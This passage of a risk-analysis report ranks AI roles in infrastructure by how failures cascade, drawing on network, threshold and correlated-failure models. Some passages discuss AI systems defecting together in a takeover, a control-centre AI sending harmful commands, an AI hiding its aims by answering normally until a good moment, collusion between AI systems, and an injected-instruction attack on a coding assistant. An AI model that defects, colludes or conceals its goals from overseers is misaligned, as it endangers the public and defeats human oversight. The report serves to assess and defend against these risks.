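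Albert and colleagues found the same contrast in a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing a random 2.5% of the nodes did not change the average route length, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it, and removing the best-connected 3% or so broke up the network. A sample of 325,729 web pages broke up when the best-connected 6.7% were removed.

If a few AI models fill most of the roles in an economy, the network that joins models to roles has hubs too. Years of small, harmless outages would then be poor evidence of what would happen if a widely used model failed.

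But these experiments only test whether nodes can still reach each other. The nodes carry no load, so the loss of one can't overload another. Albert and Barabási's review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, covers only this side of robustness, though they note that there is almost always a dynamic side too. Networks that depend on each other can also collapse more abruptly than a single network.

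### Centrality and simulated blackouts

Electricity grids are good for testing whether a node's position predicts the harm from losing it, because engineers know the physics. Two studies used similar data on the American grid but reached opposite conclusions about whether losing lightly loaded nodes causes disproportionately large failures. Both attracted attention from the government and the news media.

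Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared measures based on position with a simulation of power flows. They used a standard test grid and 40 areas of the eastern American grid, with between 336 and 1,473 nodes each and the real locations deleted. In each area they removed up to ten nodes, one at a time, in five different orders:

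- at random
- those with the most links first
- those carrying the most power first
- those carrying the least power first
- those with the highest betweenness first

They then measured the damage in three ways. The first two, the average distance between nodes and the share of generators that the average node could no longer reach, used only the map. The third was the size of the blackout in a model that recalculates power flows after each failure, disconnects overloaded lines and cuts off some demand if the generators can't meet it.

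Losing the ten nodes that carried the most power caused an average blackout of 72%, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten that carried the least power. Losing the nodes with the most links or the highest betweenness also caused worse blackouts than losing random nodes, so a node's position gave some indication of the damage its loss would cause.

Lost access to generators was a much less reliable guide to blackout size in individual cases. Across all the simulations, the correlation between the two was 0.477, so one accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.621 when Hines and colleagues removed the best-connected nodes first, but only 0.138 when they removed nodes by betweenness. Many failures that reduced access to generators by less than 10% still caused very large blackouts.

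The worst order of removal also differed across the three measures of damage. Removal by betweenness was worst for distance, removal by number of links was worst for access to generators, and removal by amount of power carried was worst for blackout size. A utility that relied on the map alone could easily spend its money protecting the wrong substations.

The main reason is that when a node fails, power redistributes across the whole grid according to physical laws, rather than moving to the nearest neighbour as many simple network models assume. A distant line may therefore overload while a neighbouring node carries no power.

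This study also used simulated blackouts, so it compares simple models with a better model rather than with real events. Hines and colleagues still think it is probably cost-effective to protect substations that carry a lot of power, have many links or have high betweenness. This supports using centrality to shortlist AI roles, but not to decide whether a role ranks third or fourth.

The best measure also varies between networks. *Map Equation Centrality* (2022) compares six measures on networks that include political blogs, yeast proteins and Facebook users, and none was best on all of them. On a power network, betweenness came last.

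### Scoring pathways

One recent method scores whole chains of dependencies. Faraji, Mouratidis and Al Zakwani (2026), in *Risk impact pathway analysis (RIPA)*, start by giving each component a risk score from public databases of software flaws. A component i then passes risk to a component j that depends on it:

risk passed on = total risk of i × (1 − resilience of i) × (1 − resilience of j) × link strength × criticality of j

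Each component's total risk is its initial risk plus all the risk it receives. The method then combines the risk passed on at each link into a score for the whole pathway.

The method was applied to 21 components of an Omani company's metering software for oil and gas. The total risk for a virtual flow meter, which estimates production from sensor readings, rose from 79.7% to 91.8% once the model included its dependencies. The totals for most components hardly changed. In a simulation, strengthening the components the method picked out reduced total risk by 78% more than strengthening the same number of components with the highest initial risk.

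That improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the same method was used to choose the components and to measure success. It was also measured against a ranking that ignores dependencies, so it doesn't show that the method works better than ordinary centrality.

Some of the numbers Faraji and colleagues report are inconsistent. They count 33 links in one place and 47 in another, and they give the company's metering analytics system a total risk of 65%, 81% or 98% depending on the passage. They also define the pathway score once as a product and once as an average. A product of fractions gets smaller with every link, while an average does not, so their finding that long chains dominate the top of the list may depend on which definition they used.

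The bigger difficulty for ranking AI roles is that the method scores the risk a component receives, not the harm it causes. Adding up the rows of the inverse instead of its columns gives the equivalent scores for the island. Freight then comes first with 2.54 and electricity last with 1.33, almost the reverse of the Katz ranking. A haulage company could use those scores to see how exposed it is, but they are little help in identifying which AI system could do the most damage.

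The formula sensibly includes resilience on both sides of a link. If a bank trained staff to release payments by hand, its resilience would rise and it would pass less risk on to the haulage companies.

### When to use centrality

Centrality is most useful when analysts know which services depend on which but not how strongly. Degree needs only yes-or-no answers, which an interviewer can collect quickly. Strength and Katz scores need the same table of link strengths as the input-output model, so an analyst who has the table may as well use the model.

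Ranking by position also suits maps too large to cover through interviews. Dueñas and Mandel (2026), in *Structural economic change under the digital transformation*, simulated 163 industries in each of 49 countries and regions, or nearly 8,000 nodes. When they made digital industries more productive, those industries became more important as direct and indirect suppliers to the rest of the economy. The simulation was a what-if exercise, not a forecast, and it allowed no new trading links. Still, the result suggests that analysts should recalculate centrality as AI use spreads.

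A sensible first screen would keep the services with the highest degree and any node with high betweenness. It should also keep every AI role that can withhold a large share of its service's output, even if few others depend on that service. Otherwise it would drop the lorry dispatcher, one of the island's most damaging roles, because freight has a degree of zero.

Missing links can distort any of these scores. Suppose the interviewers didn't learn that most phone customers on the island prepay, which means communications lose some output when payments fail. Adding that link with a strength of 0.3 raises the Katz score of payments from 1.40 to 2.52 and their eigenvector score from zero to 0.21. The betweenness of communications rises from zero to 2, because payments can now affect electricity and water through communications. Analysts should add any links they suspect and check whether the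 shortlist changes.

The scores also depend on where analysts draw the boundaries between nodes. In *Economic Networks*, each of 15 American sectors supplies every other, directly or indirectly, but when the same economy is split into 71 sectors, some, such as food shops, supply nothing to other businesses. If ten local companies with identical needs replaced the island's single water company, electricity's degree would rise from 4 to 13 and its Katz score from 3.44 to 9.94, although nobody would use more power. Weighting each node by its output solves this, since the ten companies together would have the same weight as the original one.

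A third problem is that links carry different things. The island's strength scores add together links to pumps that stop within minutes of a power cut and links to lorries that may wait days for a payment. Faraji and colleagues try to allow for this by giving cyber links four points, physical links three, geographic links two and logical links one. But many AI roles create logical links, so this scale would lower their scores. It seems better to draw separate maps for physical supplies, information and decisions, and to shortlist any role that scores highly on one of them.

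## Simulating cascading failures

Input-output models and Katz scores treat losses as proportional, but many services have tipping points, like the telephone exchange that works normally until its batteries run out. Simulations can include these tipping points. An analyst sets a rule for when a service fails, makes one service fail, then applies the rule to the others repeatedly until nothing more changes. The results depend heavily on the rule. Connecting two networks makes them safer in some simulations and makes them collapse in others.

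### Threshold models

In a threshold model, a service stops once it has lost a certain fraction of its support. Duncan Watts proposed the standard version in 2002 to explain how fads and rumours spread. *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (2010) sets out his procedure, which works like this when the thing that spreads is failure:

1. Give each node a threshold between 0 and 1.
2. Make a small number of nodes fail.
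3. Find the fraction of each remaining node's neighbours that have failed. If it exceeds the node's threshold, the node fails too.
4. Repeat step 3 until no more nodes fail. Failed nodes stay failed.

One failure can start a large cascade only if some nodes fail after losing a single neighbour. A node with four neighbours loses a quarter of its support when one of them fails, so any threshold above 0.25 protects it. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) reports that, in large random networks where every node has the same threshold, one failure can spread widely if that threshold is below 1/k, where k is the average number of links per node. Extra links therefore protect a node in this model, whereas extra contacts help a disease to spread. Large cascades are also possible in more networks when thresholds vary, so an analyst who gives every service the average threshold may underestimate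 the danger.

The island's links have different strengths, so its analysts add up the strengths of a service's links to failed suppliers. The service stops if the total reaches a threshold. The analysts have to guess this threshold, and they start with 0.6.

If communications fail, payments lose 0.6 of their support and stop. Freight has then lost 0.3 from communications and 0.4 from payments, so it stops too. Electricity loses only 0.2 and water 0.1, so both keep running. Three services are down, including communications. If electricity fails, water loses 0.6 and stops, but communications lose 0.5 and keep running. Only two services are down in that case, so communications rank first.

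The analysts then try 0.5. A communications failure still stops three services. But an electricity failure now stops communications as well as water, followed by payments and then freight, so all five services are down.

| Threshold | Services down after losing electricity | Services down after losing communications | Services down after losing payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
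| Above 0.5, up to 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.2 or less | 5 | 5 | 2 |

A change of 0.1 in the threshold, which nobody has measured, reverses the ranking. In the earlier example of expert estimates, two experts disagreed about a single link by 0.4. Running the model over the whole plausible range is more honest. If every threshold between 0.2 and 0.7 is equally likely, electricity does more damage in 60% of cases, communications does more in 20%, and they tie in the remaining 20%.

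The ranking also depends on how the analysts count harm. If they add up the output values of the stopped services, communications lead by 17 million to 3 million a day at a threshold of 0.6, and electricity leads by 20 million to 17 million at 0.5. With safety weights, electricity ranks first at both thresholds because its failure always stops the water pumps.

The reversal depends entirely on whether communications can survive without electricity, so the analysts can ask the phone company how long its batteries last instead of debating thresholds. If better batteries reduced communications' dependence on electricity from 0.5 to 0.3, an electricity failure would stop two services instead of five at a threshold of 0.5. A simulation this simple is probably most useful for finding the one fact that decides a result.

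Threshold models can also describe AI systems deciding whether to join the kind of takeover Christiano fears, where the outcome depends on how many must join before the rest follow. *Indirect tipping* (2026), a paper on sudden collective shifts in populations of AI agents, reports that theoretical models put the share needed to trigger such a shift between 10% and 40%.

### Load models

When part of a network fails, its work often moves to the parts that remain. Suppose three haulage companies on the island each carry 60 loads a day and can carry up to 80. One company's dispatch system stops, and its customers turn to the other two, which now face 90 loads each. If overloaded companies break down, all freight stops. A capacity of 90 each would have prevented this. With four such companies, each remaining company would take on only 20 extra loads, and a capacity of 80 would be enough.

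Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, simulated the same process on large networks. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest route, so a node's load is the number of shortest routes that pass through it. Its capacity is

capacity = (1 + α) × initial load

where α is the spare capacity. The loss of a node changes the shortest routes. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity fails, the routes change again, and the process continues until no node is overloaded.

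The simulations used networks of about 5,000 nodes that included a few hubs. With 20% spare capacity, losing one heavily loaded node disabled or isolated more than 3,000 others. Even when each node could carry twice its normal load, such a loss shrank the largest connected part of the network by more than 20%. Losing a random node did little damage on average. A network in which every node had three links suffered no cascades, even with 5% spare capacity.

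The comparison by Hines and colleagues showed that electricity doesn't follow shortest routes, so we can learn little about real blackouts from these figures. Overloaded nodes in the model also fail permanently, whereas a haulage company would turn some customers away. Load models are still useful for testing fallbacks. A bank may have enough staff to check payments by hand when its own AI system stops, but not when another bank's customers arrive on the same day.

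### Coupled networks

Percolation theory studies how a network falls apart as it loses nodes. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, applied it to two networks that need each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each node in network A has one partner in network B, and neither works without the other. A node must also belong to the largest connected group in its own network. The cascade goes as follows:

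1. A random share of the nodes in A fails, and their partners in B fail with them.
2. Network A breaks into pieces. Nodes outside the largest piece fail, and so do their partners.
3. Network B has now lost more nodes and breaks up in a different way, because its links run between different pairs. Nodes outside its largest piece fail, along with their partners in A.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until both networks stop shrinking.

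For random networks, one equation gives the outcome. Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial loss, k the average number of links per node within a network, and g the share still working at the end. For a single network,

g = p(1 − e^(−kg))

The term in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working group. In a coupled pair, a node needs such a link in both networks, so the chance appears twice:

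g = p(1 − e^(−kg))²

Squaring the term changes how the system fails. In a single network, g shrinks smoothly to zero as p falls to 1/k. In a coupled pair, g drops abruptly from about 1.256/k to zero when p falls to about 2.455/k.

With an average of four links per node, a single network collapses after losing 75% of its nodes, and a coupled pair collapses after losing about 39%. The pair collapses with little warning, since losing 38% of the nodes leaves about 37% working when the cascade stops, while losing 39% leaves none.

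The collapse can also develop slowly. If 40% of the nodes fail at the start, a single network keeps 53% of its nodes working. In a coupled pair, the working share falls to 53%, then 43%, 39% and 36%. An observer might reasonably think after the fourth round that the worst was over, but no working nodes remain after about 15 rounds.

Hubs make a single network more robust to random losses, as the experiments by Albert and colleagues showed. But Buldyrev and colleagues found that a wider spread in the number of links made coupled networks more fragile. One reason is that a hub can fail because its partner in the other network has few links. Another is that, if the average number of links stays the same, a network with hubs must have more poorly connected nodes.

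The model could describe an economy in which services and AI systems can't run without each other. But it makes the severe assumptions that no node has a backup and that a town cut off from the main grid by the failure can't function, even if it has its own power station.

### When connections help

Some of the same researchers soon relaxed the requirement that every node have a partner. In *Interdependent networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) let only a fraction of the nodes in each network depend on the other. When the coupling is weak enough, the networks decline gradually instead of collapsing abruptly, although failures still pass back and forth between them.

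If every node in B depends on A and both networks have the same average number of links, the collapse is abrupt only when more than about 21% of A's nodes depend on B. At that threshold, with an average of four links per node, B shrinks gradually to nothing as A's losses reach 54% of its nodes, while a fifth of A still works. In this model, an operator can prevent sudden collapse by giving enough nodes a backup, which also raises the loss the system can withstand.

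Weakening the coupling between networks may not prevent abrupt collapse if each node connects only to its nearest neighbours, as in many road and pipe networks. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) models the networks as square lattices, and any coupling makes their collapse abrupt. A single lattice breaks up after losing 41% of its nodes, and a fully coupled pair after losing 17%.

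Connections between networks can also spread load. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, modelled load as grains of sand. The grains fall on random nodes, and a node that holds more grains than it has neighbours topples, sending one grain to each neighbour. A few grains disappear as they move, so the system doesn't fill up.

They joined two such networks and varied the chance that a node had a link to the other network. Raising that chance from 0.0005 to 0.075 reduced the risk of a cascade through more than half of one network by 70%, because the neighbouring network absorbed some of the excess load. Adding still more links raised the risk again, because the neighbour's own overloads could spread back and the extra links increased the total load the system could hold.

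The best number of links for one network may not be best for the whole system. Brummitt and colleagues found that as the networks added links to reduce their own large cascades, the largest cascades across both became bigger. If the networks differed, for example in capacity, only one could have the number of links that was best for it. Two companies that agree to take over each other's work when an AI system fails could have the same problem.

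*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) is the strongest challenge to the coupled-network result because it compares different rules on the same network. Korkali's team joined a public 2,383-node model of the Polish power grid to a similar communications network. For each estimate, they simulated 1,000 failures, each removing a random 5% of the nodes, and they varied the share of grid nodes with a communications link.

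Under the rules of Buldyrev and colleagues, more links made the system steadily weaker. The other versions calculated actual power flows and let a control centre use the communications network to spot overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand before the lines failed. More links then made the grid steadily stronger, even when a loss of power could knock out the local communications node. More links increased the risk only in the harshest of these versions, in which a failed communications node immediately shut down the generators and customers at the same place. Korkali and colleagues consider that version unrealistic, since engineers design control systems to avoid such shutdowns.

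| Model | What links between the networks carry | What happens to a node that loses its partner | Effect of more links between the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buldyrev and colleagues | Essential support | It fails at once | Earlier and abrupt collapse |
| Parshani and colleagues | Essential support, for some nodes | It fails only if it depends on the partner | Gradual decline becomes abrupt collapse |
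| Brummitt and colleagues | Excess load | It keeps working unless it becomes overloaded | Fewer large cascades in each network, then more |
| Korkali and colleagues, milder versions | Measurements and commands | It keeps working without central control | Fewer large blackouts |
| Korkali and colleagues, harshest version | Measurements and commands, plus essential support | It fails at once | More large blackouts |

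These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Coupling is dangerous if a service can't work without its partner, but can be helpful if the partner only improves how the service works. An analyst can ask which case applies to each AI role. The island's electricity role is the helpful kind, because control-room staff can return to standard settings. The dispatcher is closer to the dangerous kind.

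However, the finding that connections help assumes that the control centre always tries to choose the best action. If an AI system runs the control centre and merely stops, the grid loses some help, but if it defects, it can send harmful commands over the same links, and every extra link gives it more equipment to command. Korkali and colleagues give a good argument for connecting systems to limit accidents, but they don't show that the same connections would limit the damage from a defection.

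### Cascades among AI agents

Most experiments on cascades between AI systems use small teams of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks and send each other messages. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six software frameworks for running such teams. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the instructions of the agent that started the work, then counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent did, even in some teams with an agent assigned to review the work.

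In the two frameworks with a central supervisor, an error that began with the supervisor reached all the agents, while one that began with a worker reached 10% of them in one framework and 16% in the other. Delay made errors harder to correct. In one test, intervening at the sixth step meant undoing nearly four times as much contaminated work as intervening at the second.

Xie and colleagues derive a condition for a small error to grow:

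β × r > δ

Here β is the chance that an agent picks up the error from another agent whose message it reads, and δ is the chance that it drops the error in a given round. r is the largest eigenvalue of the table of who reads whom, which also appears in eigenvector centrality. If all five members of a team read each other's messages, r is 4. If four workers exchange messages only with a supervisor, r is 2. With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.3, the error would grow in the first team (βr = 0.4 > 0.3) and die out in the second (βr = 0.2 < 0.3).

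Like eigenvector centrality, the condition only accounts for loops. If messages move in one direction down a chain, r is zero and the condition predicts no growth, but an error can still pass from each agent to the next until it reaches the end. Errors spread this way in the chain frameworks tested.

The supervisor's role helps explain an apparent conflict with *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), which found that teams with a hierarchy coped best with a faulty agent. They lost 5.5 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 10.5 in teams of equals and 23.7 in chains. The paper attributes this to a higher-level agent seeing several versions of an answer and being able to reject a bad one. A supervisor can therefore contain its workers' errors but still spread its own. A ranking should place supervising agents well above the agents they supervise.

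Errors do not always grow. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 short chains in which each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers. In chains of three, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Agents may correct each other when they can see the original question, but some or all of the improvement may instead reflect a last model that makes fewer unsupported claims. The average scores of the three AI models match the scores at the three positions exactly, so it appears that the same model always went first and another always went last.

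Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, come closest to what a ranking of AI roles needs, because they measure degrees of error. They ran the same question with and without an added error and scored how much each agent's input and output changed, from 0 to 1. They used these scores to estimate how strongly each agent passes errors on, then combined the estimates using the same series that solves the input-output model.

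Their method predicted the order of the effects well. Its average rank correlation with the measured results was 0.84, where 1 means the same order, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the team's structure. It improved much less on predicting the size of the effects, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 against 0.25 or 0.26. Rankings only need the order, so the result is encouraging for them, though in wider tests the correlation was as low as 0.50 for some subjects.

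Yu and colleagues also compared a cascade, which began with an error in one agent's input, with a common-cause failure, which began with an error in material that all the agents shared. At least in these small teams, the common cause reduced accuracy far more, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, compared with 2 to 4 for the cascade.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, reach a similar conclusion with a theoretical model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. In it, contagion among agents has a percolation threshold, and dividing the agents into separate groups can limit an outbreak. The division stops working if agents in different groups can still persuade one another, and it does not protect against a fault in an AI model that all the agents share. Their numerical examples are illustrative, and they describe fitting the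 theoretical model to real data as the central open problem.

The agents in these experiments answered questions or worked on office-style tasks, and none of them ran infrastructure. Wrong answers are much easier to produce in a laboratory than power grid failures. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) lists mapping the dependencies inside AI systems and finding ways for those systems to fail gradually among the unsolved problems.

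### Services that keep running badly

Most of the infrastructure simulations treat a node as either working or failed, which doesn't suit AI roles well. The island's threshold model shows the problem when the analysts count the share of output an AI role withholds as lost support. The fraud checker can withhold at most half of all payments. At a threshold of 0.6, payments therefore count as working and the role scores zero. At 0.5, payments count as completely stopped, although half still go through. The input-output model ranked the same role first by output value. The role that manages network traffic, third in that ranking, scores zero at any threshold above 0.2.

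Some harmful outcomes involve no failure. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes hypothetical scenarios in which AI agents trading in an electricity market copy one another and make prices swing, or learn to keep prices high without agreeing to. A model that classes each agent only as working or failed could not represent these outcomes, because every agent would count as working.

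Simulations also tend to start from normal conditions, while Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war or a disaster. Analysts can allow for this by starting the simulation under stress. If a storm had already reduced the support for each of the island's services by 0.1, a threshold of 0.6 would have the same effect as one of 0.5, and losing electricity would bring down all five services instead of two.

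Simulations need to record unnoticed errors in a service's output separately from lost output. If the island's fraud checker wrongly refused 2% of payments by value, no threshold model would register it. The direct loss would be 160,000 a day, and after 100 days it would reach 16 million, as much as if the checker had blocked everything it could for four days. Analysts could follow the example of Yu and colleagues and give each service two numbers, one for the output it has lost and one for the share of its remaining output that is wrong. They would then need to ask operators how often staff catch a wrong result before another service uses it.

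## Ranking groups of roles that could fail together

The rankings so far score one AI role at a time, as if every other AI system kept working. But Christiano worries that many systems could defect at about the same time, and two roles that look fairly harmless separately can do great damage together. Analysts therefore need scores for groups of roles, and some idea of which roles are likely to fail together.

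### Two losses at once

In the island's threshold model, a service stops once its links to failed suppliers add up to a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the operators have given their AI systems enough authority to stop a whole service, which their present systems can't do.

If electricity alone fails, water loses 0.6 of its support and communications lose 0.5, but no other service stops. If communications alone fail, payments lose 0.6, and again no other service stops. But if electricity and communications fail together, payments lose 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 and stop, and water loses 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and stops. Freight loses 0.4 from the two original failures and another 0.4 once payments stop, so it stops too, and all five services are down.

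| Services lost at the start | Services down at the end | Output lost per day (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1 | 2 |
| Communications | 1 | 3 |
| Freight | 1 | 6 |
| Payments | 1 | 8 |
| Payments and freight | 2 | 14 |
| Communications and payments | 3 | 17 |
| Electricity and communications | 5 | 20 |

Losing payments does more damage than losing any other single service, but the worst pair to lose is electricity and communications, which rank third and fourth on their own. Water and payments can each survive if either electricity or communications fails, but not if both do. An analyst who removes one service at a time will miss this. The worst pair is the same at any threshold above 0.6 and up to 0.8.

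The input-output model can't produce such a result because it is linear, so the loss from two failures is always the sum of their separate losses. If one shared model runs the communications and payments roles as they stand today, the pair scores 2.71 + 5.20 = 7.91 million a day by output value. With safety weights, it scores 1.40 + 1.10 = 2.50, more than any single role. Because the losses simply add, the worst pair is always the two worst single roles. By output value, those are payments and freight, which total 8.80 million a day.

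Adding losses can also overstate the total, because it counts a payment twice if both failures would block it. The model adds the 14% of payments that the communications role would stop to the 50% that the fraud checker would refuse, and gets 64%. If the two losses overlap at random, the total is about 57%.

Scoring every possible group is impractical because a hundred roles form 4,950 pairs and more than 75 million groups of five. So analysts need to start with roles they have reason to think would fail together.

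### Shared models and suppliers

The most obvious reason roles could fail together is that they run on the same model. ARI cites a warning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many important decisions rely on one model or algorithm and so become more prone to correlated failures. A shared supplier can also cause correlated failures without any fault in a model, as the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 showed. In July 2025, according to ARI, an attacker inserted malicious instructions into an official Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error kept them from running.

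On the island, suppose model A runs the communications and payments roles, model B runs electricity and freight, and model C runs water. Adding up the roles' scores by output value gives totals of 7.91 for A, 4.20 for B and 0.10 for C. If the banks moved the fraud checker to model C, the highest total would fall to 5.30. If they moved it to model B instead, the highest total would rise to 9.40, although the island would still use three models.

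An arrangement that looks even better gives the fraud checker its own model and pairs electricity with communications and freight with water. No model then scores above 5.20. But electricity and communications, which now share a model, are the worst pair under the threshold rule. Swapping electricity and water separates that pair and keeps the highest score at 5.20. It makes sense to use the sums to narrow down the arrangements and then check the remaining ones for dangerous pairs.

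Ranking these groups depends on knowing which model runs each role. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models. Operators could compare products from different vendors in the same way to look for an undisclosed common origin.

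### The beta factor

Reliability engineers have a simple method for estimating how often components fail together. They divide each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those with a shared cause that defeats all the components at once. The beta factor, β, is the shared fraction. If each of two components fails with probability p over some period, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

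Suppose two AI roles each fail with probability 0.01. If they fail independently, both fail with probability 0.01² = 0.0001. If a tenth of their failures are shared and the rest are independent, the probability is 0.001 + 0.009², which is about 0.0011, or about 11 times as high.

| Beta factor | Probability that both roles fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 |
| 0.46 | 0.0046 |
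| 1 | 0.01 |

Most of the risk comes from failures with a shared cause, so adding more backups reduces it little. If three roles were independent, the probability of all three failing would be 0.000001, but with a beta factor of 0.1 it stays at about 0.001.

The 0.46 in the table comes from *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which draws on a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent judges. If n judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, they are worth

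n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, that comes to about 2, and even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.44, or about 2.3. The paper's conversion to a beta factor assumes that each judge errs a tenth of the time and that a shared fault catches all of them, so it is rough. It is still about ten times the top of the range that the engineering standard IEC 61508 expects for diverse programmable electronics, 0.005 to 0.05.

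*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to three language models that read official hazard statements for nine chemicals and settled the answer by majority vote. On chemicals with several statements, the best model made no mistakes in 70 runs, while the others failed in 7 of 69 and 30 of 70. The majority vote failed in 1 of 70. Voting therefore protected against the weakest model's errors but did not clearly beat the best model.

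When the researchers then raised the shared fraction from none to all, their upper estimate of the system's failure rate rose only from 6.1% to 7.1%, partly because they defined the shared fraction relative to the best model's failures, which were rare. Assuming that the voting step failed a tenth of the time raised the estimate to 15.5%. An AI system that combines or checks other systems' work can therefore affect the failure rate more than similarity between those systems does, and it belongs in their group when analysts score them.

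Analysts who rank by average loss will miss much of this. If losses simply add up, the communications and payments roles have an average combined loss of 0.01 × 2.71 + 0.01 × 5.20, or about 0.08 million a day, whether or not they fail together. Using the same AI model for both roles makes very bad days more common and moderately bad ones rarer, but it changes the average only if the services have thresholds.

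### How alike the models' mistakes are

The best evidence on similarity between AI models comes from tests of whether they make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, perhaps partly because they mostly miss hard questions with one tempting wrong answer.

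The paper's hiring simulation shows the harm to applicants. Up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Fraud checkers at different banks might similarly refuse the same customers.

Buying from a second developer may help less than people hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

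P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For rare errors at equal rates, ρ is nearly equal to the beta factor. The researchers studied 15 models from five families, using probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to judge which claims each model accepted. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator would do better to test the specific pair than to rely on who developed the models.

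Figures for pairs can also understate the risk that a large group will fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, about twice the rate expected from the correlations between pairs. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and some of the 17 problems may be faulty.

The highest correlations need the most caution. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training data, similar training methods and similar architecture as causes. But forecasters who predict the same events are bound to share some errors, because a surprising outcome makes all of them wrong in the same direction. Two people who independently answer "50%" to every question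 have perfectly correlated errors.

### Whether alignment techniques fail together

For defection, it matters more whether developers' alignment techniques share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) begins with ten safety techniques that each fail a tenth of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together a tenth of the time, so using ten techniques is no safer than using one.

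They then judge seven real or proposed techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them. Three of the conditions are directly relevant to correlated defection: models learn early in training to fake good behaviour, AI systems collude, and good behaviour in training fails to carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Vulnerable to early deception | Vulnerable to collusion | Vulnerable to poor carry-over |
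|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the best-rated | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI feedback | An AI system does the rating, following written principles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust a model's internal representation of concepts such as honesty | Yes | No | Yes |
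| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | No | Unclear | No |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and a stronger one learns from the result | No | No | Yes |

The first three techniques are the easiest to use with today's models, and human feedback is already standard. But they share almost all their weaknesses across all seven conditions. Dung and Mai think that debate and representation engineering might make up for most of each other's weaknesses, though nobody has shown that the combination works in a leading model.

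The ratings are judgements, which the two researchers call highly exploratory. Some are hard to reconcile with their text. For example, they rate iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but write elsewhere that it may be prone to both. A shared weakness means that two techniques could fail under the same condition, but we can't infer from it how likely that condition is or whether the resulting systems would act at the same moment.

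### From shared errors to shared defection

Correlated errors are weak evidence of correlated defection. Two pupils who learned from the same faulty textbook will give the same wrong answers, but that doesn't make them likely to cheat together. Also, every model in the tests above answers the same question, while a fraud checker and a traffic manager rarely receive the same input, so their shared weaknesses might never cause errors on the same day.

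Low correlation is not very reassuring either. A system waiting for a good moment to defect would presumably answer ordinary questions correctly, so its errors would reveal little about its aims. Gorbett and colleagues describe a similar limit to one of their checks. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, and if both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The check needs no answer key, but it misses models that are consistently wrong.

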